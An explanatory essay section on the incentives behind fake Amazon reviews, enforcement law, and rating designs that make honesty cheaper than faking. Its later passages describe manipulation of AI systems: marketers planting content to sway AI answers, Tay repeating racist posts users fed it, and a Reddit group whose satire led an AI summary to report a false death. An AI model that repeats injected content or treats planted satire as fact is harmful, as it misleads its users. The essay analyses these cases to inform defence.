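Bought reviews provide unusually good evidence on whether faster removal works, because researchers have watched sellers buy them. The main study is *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022). *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (He, 2023) gives a longer account.

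Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer, by an average of $6.24. Amazon labelled the reviews as verified purchases because the reviewers had bought the product.

The researchers followed about 1,500 of these products between October 2019 and June 2020. Few were new or badly rated. The median product had 45 reviews and an average of 4.5 stars, slightly above its competitors, though earlier fake reviews may have raised that rating. Almost none came from well-known brands.

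A fake review costs the seller the product itself plus fees. It pays for itself if it leads to enough extra sales:

extra sales needed = (1 − m + sales tax + PayPal fee + commission) / (m − commission)

Here m is the share of the price left after production costs. For example, a $25 product might cost $15 to make, with an Amazon commission of 8%. A fake review then costs the seller about $19.40 and an ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of the review. If a better version costs $20 to make and sells at the same price, the review costs about $24.40 and a sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for the seller of the worse product, which is cheaper to make.

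The evidence mostly suggests that fake reviews don't help buyers. In theory they could, because a good product gains more from its first customers, who come back and recommend it. Sellers of good products might therefore buy the most reviews, much as they might advertise more. But after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by 70%, and the increase was greatest for new products. According to He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks.

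While the campaigns ran, new reviews per week roughly doubled and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The researchers conclude that buying reviews is profitable, but this is hard to check from their sales figures because the four extra units include those that the paid reviewers bought.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on similar ones. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days and the median recruiting campaign lasted six, so most sellers had finished recruiting before the deletions began.

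In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and without the usual delay. Sellers who had started recruiting reviewers around that time got almost no increase in reviews. The researchers compared 48 of their products with 987 similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon's sales rank number, which is lower for products that sell more, rose by 22% for the 48 products and fell by about 16% for the others. Since both groups had tried to buy reviews, this is good evidence that prompt deletion removes much of the reward. It isn't conclusive, because the deletions coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. The researchers adjusted for weekly changes that affected all products, but the lockdowns may have hit some products unusually hard.

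Amazon could also have made the penalty larger. The products climbed in its search results during the campaigns and kept most of that gain for at least two months afterwards. The researchers suggest that Amazon could demote the products as well as delete the reviews.

### When the platform profits too

Amazon takes a commission on the reviewer's purchase and on any sales the review brings in. In the $25 example, each commission is $2. Fake reviews can therefore raise a platform's revenue in the short run, although customers may later lose trust in it. A social network may similarly be reluctant to delete fake accounts if investors judge it by its number of users.

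The banks in McCoy's study had the same conflict of interest. A payment company might charge a risky merchant 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. The banks dropped these merchants when the card networks' fines threatened to cost them more than they earned. Laws that make platforms responsible for fake reviews could work the same way.

### Laws and enforcement

The US rule on fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans fake reviews, undisclosed reviews by company insiders and rewards that depend on a review being positive, among other practices. Violations can cost up to $53,088 each, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Even a 2% chance of one such fine should deter a seller who expected to make $1,000 from fake reviews.

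The real chance seems to be much lower. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, took its first public step 14 months later, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). The letters told the companies to stop any violations and to confirm in writing what they had done, according to Crowell's *Keeping it Real* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads them as a sign that the FTC now intends to enforce the rule on its own, not only when violations turn up in other investigations. Fines may also be hard to collect abroad. Of the products in the fake-review study whose seller's trademark record could be found, 84% came from sellers in China.

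In the same month, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order banning Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generates reviews. The FTC decided that its original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates (December 22-26, 2025)* (2026). The rule still punishes businesses that use fake reviews, but the decision makes it less risky to supply tools that can write them.

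European rules put more of the responsibility on platforms. Since May 2022, EU law has banned buying or submitting fake consumer reviews, and a site that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check this. In the UK, similar bans took effect in April 2025, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court, which could easily exceed a platform's commission on fake purchases. The authority got Google to promise stronger action against fake reviews in January 2025, and Amazon to do the same that June.

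China has gone furthest against marketing aimed at AI answers. Some months after the March 2026 broadcast about the trade, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the national internet regulator had made "AI data poisoning" a priority in a campaign against misuse of AI. Existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and personal rights cover much of the conduct, but officials have brought few cases. Each article may look like ordinary promotion, and investigators can see the pattern only by comparing many of them. AI answers are also hard to reproduce, and the client, the marketing company and the AI platform can each blame another.

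Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the newspaper that the legal test is whether the content is untrue. That test is easier to apply than Google's spam rules, which depend on why somebody published a page. It would cover invented experts and rankings, but not fifty coordinated articles that praise a product without saying anything false.

### Making honesty cheaper than faking

Strategic classification, the field that the test for gaming and improvement comes from, offers a way to reduce the incentive through the scoring rule itself. Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the standard model in 2016. The platform first announces a rule f. A person with features x then changes them to whatever x′ gives the highest value of

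benefit × f(x′) − cost of moving from x to x′

The platform anticipates this and picks the rule that works best after people have responded.

Suppose a booking site wants to label hotels as "recommended" if their honest average is at least 4.0 stars. The label is worth $500 a month to a hotel, and each 0.1 stars of fake improvement costs $100 a month. If the site sets the bar at 4.0, every hotel between 3.5 and 4.0 can profit by cheating. If it sets the bar at 4.5, no hotel below 4.0 can profitably reach it. The hotels that deserve the label then get it, but one with an honest average of 4.2 has to spend $300 a month on fake ratings to keep it.

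A better solution is to reward something that is cheaper to earn than to fake. Suppose a hotel could rent better beds for $400 a month and get 40 more good ratings and 20 more returning guests. Fake ratings cost $2 each, so the owner could buy 40 for $80 instead. But to fake a returning guest, he has to book a two-night stay in his own hotel, which costs $30 in commission. Faking 20 would cost $600, which is more than the beds.

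| The label requires | Cost with better beds | Cost of faking | Better choice for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 more good ratings | $400 | $80 | Fake the ratings |
| 20 more returning guests | $400 | $600 | Get the beds |

Under the second rule, an owner who can improve will do so rather than fake, however much the label is worth, because faking always costs $200 more. An owner who can't improve, perhaps because the hotel is beside a motorway, can only fake, which is worthwhile if the label is worth $1,000 but not if it is worth $500. So under this rule too, the label must be worth less than a convincing fake costs.

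It also requires the platform to know what causes the signal, as Miller and colleagues showed. A hotel beside a hospital may have many returning guests despite terrible beds. A new hotel has no returning guests, so the rule makes it harder for honest newcomers to get noticed.

Rewarding improvement can make faking easier in other ways. In a second essay, on mobile games, He used a model fitted to real data to predict how developers would respond to different rating systems. In the model, giving more weight to recent ratings substantially increased how often developers improved their games, because new work affected the displayed score sooner. But fake ratings would also affect the score sooner. If a site counted only the latest 40 ratings, a product with 5,000 ratings would be as easy to manipulate as one with 40.

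AI assistants can apply the same principle to their sources. According to Beijing Youth Daily, DeepSeek ranks government websites, official company sites and central news media highest. This makes a false claim more expensive to plant, but not prohibitively expensive. One marketing company told the newspaper that it already pays to place content on news sites because AI models give them more weight.

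### Manipulators who don't want money

Pranksters and activists also weigh effort against reward, but their reward may be a laugh or a political point, which blocking payments can't remove. In late 2003, bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's official biography. It became Google's top result for the phrase, although the words did not appear on the page. Such campaigns became known as Google bombing. There was no payment to block, and each participant only had to add a link on their own blog. Google could still change how it counted such links, and did so in 2007.

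In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations with Twitter users. People on message boards encouraged one another to feed it racist and sexist remarks, and it soon began posting its own. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. Quick removal does little to reduce a reward that comes all at once. Here the reward was amusement, and screenshots of Tay's posts had spread before it went offline.

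A Reddit group that plants falsehoods for AI systems had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI summary said for a time that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Few human readers would have believed one of the posts behind this, which said that Vice President JD Vance had bitten him and had died aged 205. The case shows that planted posts can affect answers about a very famous person, though AdNews doesn't say how many users saw the false answer or how long it lasted.

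Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because the posts were clearly satire. Exempting satire is reasonable for human readers, but it doesn't protect an AI system that treats satire as fact. News coverage of a false answer may also be part of the reward, and neither Reddit nor DuckDuckGo can remove that part.

Political campaigns often have far more money than pranksters, and they work to a deadline. If a planted claim only has to last until election day, a platform that deletes it 53 days later removes none of the reward.
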